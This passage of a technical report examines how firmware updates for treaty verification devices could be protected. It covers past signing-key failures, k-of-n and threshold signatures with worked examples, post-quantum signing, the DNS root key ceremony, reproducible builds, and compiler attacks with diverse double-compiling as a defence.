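| SolarWinds, 2020 | Compromised build | Up to 18,000 customers | Discovered about nine months after the first bad release | Only by rebuilding the software independently |
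| NVIDIA mining limit, 2021 | Mistaken release | One model of graphics card | NVIDIA withdrew the file, but copies still worked | Probably, by testing it |
| NVIDIA certificates, 2022 | Stolen key | Windows computers that accepted old certificates | A block rule on each computer | Yes |
| MSI, 2023 | Stolen key | Firmware keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 116 | Impossible for Boot Guard keys on machines already sold | Yes |
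| PKfail, 2024 | Reused test key | More than 800 product models | New firmware for each model | Yes, with a key of its own |
| AMD microcode, 2025 | Faulty check | Five generations of processors | About 12 weeks to a fix, then installation on each machine | No |
| Supermicro BMCs, 2025 | Faulty check | Selected server boards | A first fix in January, a further one in September | No |

**Stolen keys.** In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. The group leaked, among other files, two certificates and their private keys, which NVIDIA had used to sign Windows drivers. NVIDIA did not use them to sign GPU firmware, but criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted them because of an exception for old drivers.

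Microsoft began requiring its own signature on new Windows drivers in 2016, so without that exception, a thief with only NVIDIA's key could not have produced a new driver that Windows would accept. Parties to a treaty that introduced joint signing would also be tempted to keep accepting firmware signed under the old arrangement, which would let anyone with a stolen old key bypass joint signing.

The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, did more lasting damage. A ransomware group published the company's files in 2023, and the firmware security company Binarly found signing keys among them, including some for Boot Guard, Intel's start-up check. The processor permanently stores a hash of the Boot Guard key, so MSI could not replace the key on computers it had already sold. The stolen keys would have been useless on their own if a second signature, from a key stored at another organisation,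 had been required.

Many computer makers buy their start-up firmware from AMI, which provided a test key for use during development. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace it before selling anything, but many did not, and the private half eventually leaked. Binarly disclosed the problem in 2024 under the name PKfail, after finding such test keys in firmware released over 12 years. The affected makers included Dell, Intel and Supermicro.

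The sample key was a Platform Key, which controls the lists of signatures that a computer accepts and forbids. Anyone who held it could add their own key to the accepted list. Requiring a second signer would have blocked this, provided that signer had generated its own key. If both signers had bought the same firmware package and kept its sample key, one person could have produced both signatures.

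**Faulty checks.** Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that determines how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD signs the microcode for its processors, but Google researchers found that the processors checked signatures with an unsuitable function. This let the researchers create microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's. As a demonstration, they made the instruction that produces random numbers always return 4. The attack requires administrator access, which a prover has on every server in its own data centre.

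Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December, before the public disclosure in February 2025. The flaw also threatened AMD's confidential-computing feature, so AMD let remote customers confirm through attestation that a server had the fix.

Supermicro's BMC used information inside an update file to determine which parts of the file to check. NVIDIA's security researchers found the problem, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. Binarly later found a way to bypass that fix, as well as a related flaw in another check, and Supermicro issued further fixes in September. Malicious BMC firmware can survive reinstallation of the server's operating system.

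Extra signers would not have helped in either case. AMD's processors would have accepted a second forged signature if they had checked it with the same function, and additional genuine signatures don't help if the device checks the wrong part of the file. Protecting against these failures would require better checking code or a second device that checks the file differently.

In 2021, NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060 graphics card with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep the cards available for gamers. The company said that the driver, chip and firmware worked together to prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks, NVIDIA itself published a test driver that removed it in some configurations, because the release accidentally included code meant for internal development.

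This is the closest commercial precedent for a ruleset on a treaty device. The signature was genuine and nobody had attacked the company. A second approver who ran a mining program on the new driver would probably have noticed the change, but one who only confirmed that the file came from NVIDIA would have signed it. When Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA the following year, one of its demands was that the company remove the mining limit from its cards.

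SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Attackers planted an implant on its build platform, and SolarWinds then signed the altered product and distributed it as an ordinary update, so the attackers did not need to steal the signing key. The first malicious release went out in March 2020, and investigators discovered the attack that December. A second company that added its signature to the finished file would have approved the same malicious code. To catch the change, it would have had to build the program from the source code on its own computers and compare the result with SolarWinds' file.

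## Requiring several parties to sign

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that at least k of n authorised parties sign every update to the guarantee processor, to avoid relying on a single signer. The device can store all n public keys and count valid signatures. Alternatively, it can store a single public key, with the matching signing key split among the parties so that at least k of them must cooperate to produce a signature.

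### Counting separate signatures

Petrie and Aarne call their pseudocode for the counting method Algorithm 1. It takes four inputs: the firmware file, a list of signatures that each carry a signer's name, a table of authorised names with their public keys, and the number k. The device then works as follows:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file.
2. It creates an empty set for the names of signers whose signatures pass.
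3. It takes the next signature on the list. If the name is not in the table of authorised signers, it skips to the following one.
4. If the name is already in the set, it also skips.
5. It looks up the public key for that name and checks the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, the name joins the set.
6. As soon as the set holds k names, the device accepts the update.
7. If the list runs out first, the device rejects the update.

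Suppose the authorised signers are A, B, C, D and E, with k equal to 3, and someone submits an update with six signatures.

| Signature | What the device does | Names in the set |
|---|---|---|
| A, valid | Adds A | 1 |
| A, the same signature again | Skips it as a repeat | 1 |
| X, valid under X's own key | Skips it because X is not authorised | 1 |
| B, corrupted | Checks it and finds it invalid | 1 |
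| B, valid | Adds B | 2 |
| C, valid | Adds C and accepts the update | 3 |

A name joins the set only after its signature is found valid, so B's corrupted signature does not prevent a later valid one from counting. Otherwise, anyone who handled the file could block an update by inserting a bogus signature in B's name ahead of the real one.

### What the signed file must contain

Algorithm 1 verifies that k listed signers signed this exact file. It has no input for the file's version, the device's type or the date, so other code has to check those using information the signers put in the file.

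The signed file needs a security version number for rollback protection, because the signatures on an old, flawed version would still be valid. It must also name the device type, because a power sensor and a guarantee processor might hold the same list of signers and would then accept each other's firmware. If firmware is to lapse after three months, the expiry date must be in the signed file too, or an operator could change it. As Supermicro's faulty check shows, all these fields must lie inside the part of the file that the device hashes.

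A signature also remains valid after its signer withdraws approval. A and B might sign a draft in March, find a flaw and announce that they no longer approve it. If C signs the same file in June, the device still counts three signatures. Writing an installation deadline into the file would limit how long an abandoned draft remains dangerous.

Because the set in step 2 holds names rather than keys, one signer can submit the same signature under both A and B and count twice if the table lists the same public key for both, as it might after a mistake like PKfail. A device can easily reject a table with duplicate keys, but it cannot detect that two different keys belong to the same person, so the parties would have to watch each other generate keys.

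The number k is also an input, so other code chooses it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. An attacker who could pass off new firmware as a parameter change would then need fewer signatures. If k is 1, any one signer controls the device, and if k is larger than n, the device can never accept another update. Since an update may change k, the device should reject any value outside fixed limits.

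### Splitting one signing key

The other method starts from a secret-sharing scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The scheme relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

For a 2-of-3 example, let the secret be 7 and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Choose a line that has the value 7 at x = 0, with a random slope of 3:

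f(x) = 7 + 3x

The three holders get the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3. A receives 10, B receives 13, which becomes 2, and C receives 16, which becomes 5. A line changes by the same amount at every step, so f(1) − f(0) = f(2) − f(1). A and B can therefore recover the secret as

f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which becomes 7.

A alone learns nothing. For each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives a line that passes through A's point, and A has no reason to prefer any of them. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer uses a parabola in place of the line, because three points determine a parabola. In general, k holders recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weight of holder i is

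λᵢ = the product of j / (j − i) over all the other holders j taking part.

For A and B this gives 2 and −1, the numbers in the calculation above.

Whoever chose that line, however, knew the secret from the start. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes this role as a trusted dealer, who has to generate good random numbers, keep the secret confidential and delete it after handing out the shares. Rival states are unlikely to agree on a dealer, but they can avoid needing one with distributed key generation, in which each party draws its own line, sends every other party one value from it, and adds up the values it receives.

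| Line | Value for A (x = 1) | Value for B (x = 2) | Value for C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's: 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| B's: 9 + x | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| C's: 5 + 8x | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Total: 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The totals are the same shares as before, but this time nobody has seen the secret 7, because each party knows only its own line.

The parties still need a public key and a way to catch anyone who sends false values. They get both by raising a public number to secret powers. In this example, the public number is 2 and results are taken modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. A publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁵ = 9, which correspond to the two numbers in A's line. B, who received a 3 from A, calculates 2³ = 8 and checks that 16 × 9² is also 8. A false value would have failed this test. Multiplying the values the three parties published for their constants, 16, 6 and 9, gives the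 group's public key, 13, which equals 2⁷. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can work out the secret from the public key. Full protocols also make each party prove that it knows its own secret constant, so that nobody can choose a contribution that cancels out the others.

### Signing without reassembling the key

If the holders had to recover the key each time they signed, the computer that did so could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this. FROST, the scheme that Connolly and colleagues specify, produces Schnorr signatures, a widely used type that suits splitting because it needs only addition and multiplication. A single signer with secret s draws a secret nonce r and publishes R = 2ʳ. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a challenge c, and calculates

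z = r + c·s

The signature is the pair (R, z). A device verifies it by checking that 2ᶻ equals R times the c-th power of the public key.

In FROST, a coordinator passes messages between the signers but holds no secrets. Here A and B sign, with shares 10 and 2:

1. Each signer draws two nonces and publishes 2 raised to each of them. A draws 3 and 4, and B draws 6 and 2.
2. The coordinator sends both signers the message and the published values. Each signer hashes these to get a binding factor for every participant. Suppose that the factors are 3 for A and 5 for B.
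3. Each signer multiplies their second nonce by their binding factor and adds the first nonce. A gets 3 + 4 × 3 = 15, which becomes 4, and B gets 6 + 2 × 5 = 16, which becomes 5. From the published values, everyone can calculate R = 2⁹ = 6 without learning either nonce.
4. The signers compute the challenge. Suppose that c is 4.
5. Each signer multiplies their share by its weight and by c, and adds their combined nonce. A returns 4 + 2 × 10 × 4 = 84, which becomes 7. B returns 5 − 2 × 4 = −3, which becomes 8.
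6. The coordinator adds 7 and 8 to get z = 15, which becomes 4.

The device calculates 2⁴ and 6 × 13⁴ modulo 23 and gets 16 for both, so it accepts the signature. This is the same check it would use for a single signer.

The binding factors tie each signer's contribution to one message and one group of signers. Without them, an attacker who ran several signing sessions at once could combine the contributions into a forgery. Signers need to take even more care not to reuse nonces. Each contribution is an equation with three unknowns (two nonces and the signer's share), so using the same nonces in three sessions could reveal the share.

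A FROST signing attempt also fails if one of the chosen signers refuses or sends a bad contribution, and the coordinator then has to start again with a different group. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad contribution by checking it against that signer's public value. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message so that they do not sign whatever the coordinator sends. For firmware, that means reviewing the whole file.

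### Which method suits a treaty

The sizes in this table are for Ed25519, a common signature scheme that FROST supports.

| | Separate signatures, 3 of 5 | Threshold signature, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of who signed | In the update itself | Only in the signers' records |
| Public keys in the device | Five, 160 bytes in total | One, 32 bytes |
| Signatures in the update | Three, 192 bytes in total | One, 64 bytes |
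| Replacing a signer | Every device needs a new list | The holders exchange new shares |
| Changing k | Every device needs a new value | Devices stay the same |
| Making a signature | Each party signs when it is ready | The chosen signers complete two rounds together |

The main advantage of a threshold signature is that signers can be replaced without changing the public key in every device. The few hundred bytes it saves hardly matter next to firmware of several megabytes. To remove C from the group above, A and B could help draw a new line with the same secret, such as 7 + 6x, which gives the holders at positions 1, 2 and 3 new shares of 2, 8 and 3. C's old share doesn't fit the new line. However, any two old shares still recover the secret, so this works only if A and B delete theirs.

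The same flexibility is a serious drawback in a treaty. The holders could change the rule from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5, or three of them could rebuild the whole key and give a copy to one government. Neither action would change the public key, so an inspector examining the device would find nothing wrong. With separate keys, the inspector can read the list of signers and the value of k from the device.

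Separate signatures also leave better evidence after a bad update. Anyone can see which three parties approved it, whereas a FROST signature looks the same whichever three took part. Honest signers could archive their contributions as proof, but conspirators would not. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party did not sign something is harder in any design, and would probably require evidence from every device that holds that party's private key.

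Separate signatures therefore look like the better choice for the devices themselves, but threshold signatures could still be useful within an approver. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a collective approver. The bloc could split its key among its members, and the devices would count its signature as one. It could also change its membership without any changes to the devices.

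### How many signatures to require

A higher k makes it harder to steal enough keys but easier to block an update. If an attacker compromises each of n keys with probability p, and the keys fall independently, the chance of losing at least k of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. Take five keys and p = 0.05. Exactly three fall with probability 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%, and adding the small chances of four or five gives 0.12%.

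Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is three under a 3-of-5 rule. The table uses a probability of 0.1 that each signer refuses a given update. Both probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for states.

| Signatures required | Attacker gets enough keys | Refusals block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
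| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Moving from three signatures to four makes a successful theft almost 40 times less likely and a blocked update almost ten times more likely. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, only a few major states or blocs are approvers, and all of them must sign. If three approvers each independently refused a tenth of updates, 27% of updates would be blocked. Aarne and Petrie accept this because states will want a veto over new rules, and they add a separate procedure to keep existing firmware running.

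All these figures depend on the signers being independent, which allied states are not. They share intelligence, may respond to pressure from the same partner, and may buy their signing equipment from the same supplier. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each state several representatives who could vote differently, but expect that each state would make its representatives vote as a bloc.

Suppose that three of the five signers are close allies whose keys are always compromised together, still with probability 0.05. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker then succeeds 5% of the time, about 43 times as often as with independent signers. If the allies also refuse together, they block 10% of updates instead of 0.9%. Even a pair of allies raises the attacker's chance of success to 0.7%. Similarly, a 1% chance that all five signers' equipment shares an exploitable flaw would raise the total risk from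 0.12% to 1.1%.

Adding more allies to the list would not help much. A better rule would require three signatures, with at least one from outside the alliance. In the example with three allies, an attacker would then need the allies' keys and at least one of the other two, which happens 0.5% of the time. Refusals would block only slightly more updates, 10.9% instead of 10%. Algorithm 1 as written treats all signers alike, but Petrie and Aarne allow for more complex rules.

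### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the signing key from the public key in schemes such as Ed25519 and FROST. Treaty devices may spend years in service with keys chosen at the factory. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for these devices, noting that AI might speed up progress in quantum computing.

One family of such signatures uses only hash functions. To sign a single bit, the signer first prepares two secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their hashes. The signer then reveals the number that matches the bit, and anyone can hash it to check. Each pair is safe to use only once, because anyone can sign either value once both numbers are public. The standardised schemes LMS and XMSS use a more compact version and join many one-time keys under one public key. A tree of hashes ten levels high covers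 1,024 one-time keys, enough for a firmware release every month for 85 years.

Signers who use LMS or XMSS must keep a reliable record of which one-time keys they have used. Restoring a signing machine from an old backup could make it reuse a key, which would let an attacker forge signatures. According to ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), NIST approved these schemes in 2020, but some of its restrictions made them much less practical, and it is now revising the standard. *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025) defines versions of LMS with much smaller signatures.

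SLH-DSA, another hash-based standard, needs no such record, but its signatures are 8 to 50 KiB (Kelsey, 2024, *FIPS 205 Status Update*). NIST's *Call for comments* (April 2026) presented draft versions with smaller signatures for uses such as firmware, with a limit of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) signatures per key. A treaty would need far fewer for firmware.

ML-DSA, NIST's main general-purpose standard for quantum-resistant signatures, also needs no record of used keys. It relies on different mathematics, based on lattices, and its signatures are 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes long.

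**Splitting quantum-resistant keys.** FROST combines signers' contributions by simple addition, which hash-based signatures don't allow. Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas (2026) present a result covering all the hash-based schemes in practical use, and consider it a strong argument against SLH-DSA where threshold signing may be needed. *Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) offers threshold versions of LMS and XMSS, but these require a trusted dealer and several gibibytes of shared data. The signatures pass an ordinary LMS check, and the signers can use devices as simple as smart cards. Kelsey and colleagues add that many signers' devices would have to fail at once before the group reused a one-time key. The scheme would suit a company protecting its own key, but rival states would still have to trust the dealer.

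ML-DSA signing is hard to split among several parties because a signer must discard some attempts. The formula resembles Schnorr's, with a random mask added to a value that depends on the secret, but the numbers have to stay small. If the mask is chosen evenly from −100 to 100 and the secret shifts it by at most 5, a result of 105 would reveal that the shift was +5. The signer therefore discards any result outside −95 to 95, and within that range every result is equally likely whatever the secret is. Several signers would have to carry out this test together without showing one another the discarded results.

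Shamir's method makes the problem worse because its weights can be very large. Older schemes hid the large numbers with even larger random noise. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that this increases signatures to about 17 KB. That is about five times the normal size, so a standard device would reject them.

Newer schemes produce standard signatures. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026) describes one for up to six parties, and its designers are preparing a version for NIST called Mithril. In *Mithril*, Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) replace Shamir's shares with many small pieces that add up to the key. For a 3-of-5 rule, there are ten pieces and each party holds six, so any two parties together lack at least one piece and any three together have them all. The pieces stay small, but their number grows quickly with the size of the group.

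*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) supports any number of parties and needs only one or two rounds of messages once the signers know what they are signing. The one-round version relies on a trusted hardware enclave. The two-round version requires n to be at least 2k − 1, which allows 3-of-5 but rules out 4-of-5.

TALUS also limits how often a group can use its key. Its mask is the sum of the signers' separate masks, and sums cluster around the middle, as two dice show 7 more often than 2. Results then cluster around the secret shift, and enough signatures reveal it. Kao and Chang prove that, at the middle of the three security levels, any scheme that produces standard ML-DSA signatures and discloses such a sum reveals the key after about 2³⁰ signatures. Because of a further leak in their design, they require a new key after about 2¹⁴, or 16,384, signatures. That is enough for a daily firmware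 release for 45 years, but not for signing individual licences for a million chips with the same key. Part of the security estimate rests on a model rather than a proof, and the proven minimum against one attack is as low as 2⁴⁹ steps, which a state could manage.

Quorus, a rival scheme, avoids the clustering but needs 16 to 29 rounds of messages per signature, by Kao and Chang's count. That would be slow for a busy website, but a group that signs firmware once a month could easily tolerate the delay.

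None of these schemes is a standard yet. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designers to submit theirs in January 2026. NIST (2026) lists 60 entries from three rounds of previews, including three ways to split ML-DSA signing (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) and two ways to split hash-based signing. The Mithril and TALUS teams report patents or pending patents that may apply. The last preview talks took place in October 2026, and NIST had not yet set deadlines for full submissions.

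Parties to a treaty that counts separate signatures do not have to wait for any of this. Each approver can generate its own ML-DSA key and sign normally, and the device can run Algorithm 1 with an ML-DSA check in step 5. Even at the highest security level, three signatures and five public keys take only about 27 kilobytes.

### The internet's root key ceremony

People from different countries already meet regularly to use a shared key. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and one root key anchors the signatures that protect those translations from tampering. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, has held key ceremonies for this key about four times a year since 2010, alternating between sites in California and Virginia.

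At each site, a tamper-resistant machine holds the key. Seven volunteers from the internet community have access to the smart cards that activate the machine, and at least three of them must normally take part. Seven other people hold what is needed to restore the key from a backup, and five of them must take part to restore it. Staff follow a published script while auditors watch, and ICANN streams the event online.

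A 3-of-7 rule has worked in ICANN's ceremonies for more than 15 years, but this is weaker evidence that it would work for a treaty. ICANN keeps the complete key in its own machine, in its own building, and the volunteers control access to the key without holding any part of it. The volunteers are also colleagues with a common purpose. Rival states would probably want to keep their own keys on their own equipment and send witnesses to one another's key-generation ceremonies.

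Such a schedule has to allow for disruptions like the two that occurred in 2020. In February, a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days. In April, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN and watched remotely while staff carried out the ceremony. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to reduce the need for another meeting. Those volunteers trusted ICANN with their keys, but a state might not send its key to a rival's capital.

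The root key proved harder to replace than to use. ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year, after data suggested that many network operators' systems had not yet picked up the new key. A treaty whose devices each store the signers' keys would face the same problem each time a signer changed.

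## Reproducible builds: tying a binary to its source code

Approvers review source code but sign a binary, which few people can read. In the SolarWinds attack, a compromised build computer produced a binary that did not match the source code. Five rival states could all sign such a binary if they relied on one company to compile it.

Reproducible builds let approvers compile the source themselves and check that they get the same file. Identical copies produced independently by several people are strong evidence that nobody tampered with any of the builds, as Cascadian and Lamb (2025) argue in *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!* A signature identifies who approved a file but doesn't link it to particular source code, as a matching rebuild does.

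### What counts as reproducible

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from a volunteer project that grew out of the Debian Linux distribution, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts. The source is usually one exact revision of the code. The environment includes the compiler and its settings, along with the libraries it uses and their versions. The software's authors specify in advance which outputs, or artifacts, must match. For a treaty device, the artifact would be the exact file that the device hashes before checking signatures.

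The software's developers also decide which features of the build environment matter. A build that gave the same result only on one particular computer could meet the definition, but everyone would depend on that computer. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists features that may differ between the original builder and a rebuilder but should not affect the output, including the clock, the processor model, the number of cores, the kernel version and the order of files on disk.

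Rebuilders also need to know which source code and build environment to use. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls an artifact verifiable only if someone who starts with only the published file can find out enough about its source and environment to reproduce it. Debian records this information for each package in a .buildinfo file.

### How rival approvers would use it

No treaty has such a procedure yet, but the parts exist in civilian projects. One version would run as follows:

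1. The developers propose a revision, and every approver records the hash of the complete source.
2. The approvers agree on a build record that identifies the compiler, libraries and settings by their hashes.
3. Each approver reviews the source and compiles it on its own computer, disconnected from any network.
4. Each approver hashes its binary, joins that hash to a secret random number, and publishes the hash of the two together.
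5. After everyone has published, the approvers reveal their random numbers and the hashes of their binaries.
6. If all the binary hashes match, the approvers sign. If not, nobody signs until they have explained the difference.

Step 4 stops an approver that compiled nothing from copying a rival's answer, although two allies could still share a result in private.

Step 1 matters because the code people review is not always the code they compile. In 2024 a developer noticed a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Matching archives to repositories can be hard. The July report of Reproducible Builds (2026) describes *VCAligner*, a study of 2,984 Python packages in which the usual method, relying on version labels, failed for 15%.

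If all the hashes must match, one honest builder can expose an attack even if the attacker has infected every other approver's build computer. But one obstructive state can also hold up an update by publishing a false hash. Others can test this objection, unlike an ordinary veto, by asking the objector for its binary and repeating the build.

The nearest civilian equivalent is a tool that kpcyrd (2025) announced in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*. It installs a Debian package only if at least a chosen number of the user's trusted rebuilders have reproduced it. The *repro-threshold* documentation describes the tool as very experimental and states its main assumption, that no group of rebuilders large enough to reach the threshold is colluding. Users can also exempt packages that nobody can yet reproduce, such as the Linux kernel. If a treaty had a similar list of exemptions, attackers could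 use it to choose where to hide their changes.

### Why honest builds differ

Two people who compile the same source code often get different files, because build tools copy details about the computer or when the build ran into their output.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler writes the build date into the file | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a standard setting, to the date of the last source change |
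| File order | Two disks list the same files in different orders, and the tools join them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Build path | Error messages contain the name of the builder's folder | Use the same folder name everywhere, or remove it |
| Parallelism | Jobs on several cores finish in a different order each time | Join the results in a fixed order |
| Random values | The tools draw a new identifier or random seed for each build | Fix the seed, or calculate the identifier from the source |
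| Machine details | The file records the kernel version, time zone or number of cores | Leave them out, or give everyone the same values |

The toy hash from the measured-boot example, the remainder when n² is divided by 997, shows how a compilation date can change a binary's hash. Suppose the correct program is 773 and the compiler adds the day of the month to it. A compiles it on 5 March and B on 6 March. In the last row, malware on B's computer changes the program to 776.

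| | Binary with build day | Hash | Binary with fixed date | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77305 | 160 | 77301 | 873 |
| B, clean computer | 77306 | 236 | 77301 | 873 |
| B, infected computer | 77606 | 675 | 77601 | 306 |

If the file contains the build day, A and B get different hashes whether or not B's computer is infected. If both instead record 1 March, the date of the last source change, their hashes differ only when someone has altered the program.

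The parties could instead inspect each difference and excuse the harmless ones. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that even tracing a difference to a timestamp can take considerable work. Attackers could also exploit any field that inspectors ignore. For example, firmware might contain a hidden rule that pauses the operation counter whenever the "timestamp" ends in a certain digit.

Developers can find these problems with tools such as diffoscope, which unpacks two files and shows where they differ, and disorderfs, which shuffles the order of files to reveal builds that depend on it. Many differences are still hard to diagnose automatically. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, searched 86,317 mismatched packages for four common causes. They ran all their rebuilds in 2024, and none of the originals dated from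 that year, so they could find embedded dates by searching the new files for "2024". Dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages, environment variables in 2.2%, build identifiers in 2.2% and descriptions of the machine in 1.3%. Together, the four causes accounted for only 19.7% of the packages.

### How often builds match

| Software | Comparison | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PCs | Packages as shipped, May 2026 | 97.2% |
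| Debian's next release, for RISC-V processors | Packages as shipped, May 2026 | 91.6% |
| Security updates to Debian's current release, for ordinary PCs | Packages as shipped, May 2026 | 82.7% |
| Nix package collection | Rebuilds of 17 snapshots from 2017–2023 | 69–91%, apart from a dip in 2020 |
| Popular Python packages | Rebuilds with two automatic tools, 2026 | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images from public projects | Repeat builds with unchanged settings, 2026 | 2.7% of those that built |

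The Debian figures come from Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026). Debian also runs a stress test that varies the build environment. Reproducible Builds reports that 96.3% of the next release's 37,679 source packages passed it on ordinary PCs. Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, says the comparison with shipped packages matters more to users because it covers the binaries they run.

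In May 2026 Debian began blocking new packages from its next release if it could not reproduce them, and existing packages if they had stopped being reproducible. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages", though the team still grants exceptions. Levsen expects it will take a few more years for all 42,000 source packages to match on all eight supported processor types. The lower reproducibility rate for security updates comes from a small sample, in which 15 source packages failed, but it matters because approvers would have the least time to investigate a mismatch in an urgent patch.

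Malka and colleagues studied 709,816 builds in Nix, whose recipes specify each package's build environment exactly. The study took 14,296 hours of computing and showed that one tool can make thousands of builds unreproducible. In June 2020, the share of reproducible Python packages fell to 6% because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled files.

The low figures for Python and Docker mostly concern projects that did not need reproducible builds. A study that Reproducible Builds summarised in February 2026 found that different settings raised the share of matching Docker images from 2.7% to 21.3%. *No Snake Oil*, the Python study, also tested a looser standard that ignores differences its software classifies as harmless, and 60% to 79% of rebuilds from equivalent source passed. In a treaty, every party would also have to trust that software. A treaty device needs only one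 reproducible program, and its developers could spend months removing every difference, although device firmware adds other obstacles.

A build can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps, had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible when it published them. Researchers could later rebuild 83% of these, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures to build. In *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026), kpcyrd argues that a later failure does not undermine checks made at release, but prevents anyone from proving the match to an auditor afterwards. The parties to a treaty would need that proof when a new state joined or an old update came under suspicion, so they should each archive the compiler and every library.

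Few organisations do this checking. Levsen counts five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. The Debian Wiki's public list includes the Reproducible Builds project, people from two companies and a few individuals. Levsen, who runs the main rebuilder, asked an audience of Debian developers whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that collects signed results from independent Nix builders. The system has gathered more than 150,000 reports but still depends on one central server.

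Another weakness of most of these rebuilders is that they install the compiler named in the original build record, usually as a binary from the distribution's own archive. The Nix study also downloaded prebuilt build environments, and *Nix* (2026) judges that building them from scratch would hardly have changed the results. That is reasonable for measuring accidental differences, but if an attacker had altered the shared compiler, every rebuild would contain the same malicious code and every hash would match.

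### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It exploits the fact that developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Applied to a treaty device, it would work like this:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the operation counter and makes it skip every second operation.
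2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and deletes the additions from the source.

The source code of both the compiler and the firmware is now clean, but compiling the clean compiler source with the infected compiler binary produces another infected compiler. All five approvers could read every line of both programs, find nothing, compile the firmware on separate computers and get the same faulty binary.

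Simpler attacks on compilers have already happened. In 2015 attackers circulated an altered copy of Apple's development tools, later known as XcodeGhost, which added malicious code to iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. XcodeGhost did not copy itself into new compilers, so developers could remove the malicious code by installing genuine tools and recompiling their apps.

### Checking one compiler with another

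David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of different origin. Write C[s] for the binary that compiler C produces from source s. Suppose that the parties want to check a compiler binary A against its source s, and that A reproduces itself when it compiles s, so A[s] = A. They take another compiler, T, and compile twice:

X = T[s]

Y = X[s]

X and A contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A is clean, both are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Therefore Y = X[s] = A[s] = A. An infected A would also reproduce itself, but X would not contain the infection, so Y would differ from A.

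In a 2009 dissertation Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the method to GCC, a compiler behind much of the world's Linux software. The method relies on several assumptions:

- T does not insert a matching attack when it compiles s. T may be slow, or even contain a backdoor aimed at some other program.
- T can handle the version of the programming language in which the authors wrote s.
- Compiling s is deterministic, since an embedded date would make Y differ from a clean A.
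- The computers that run the test do not alter the results.

This test suits rival states because each can choose its own compiler T and repeat the test on its own machines. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant compatible attacks in A and in every state's T.

### Building a compiler from a small seed

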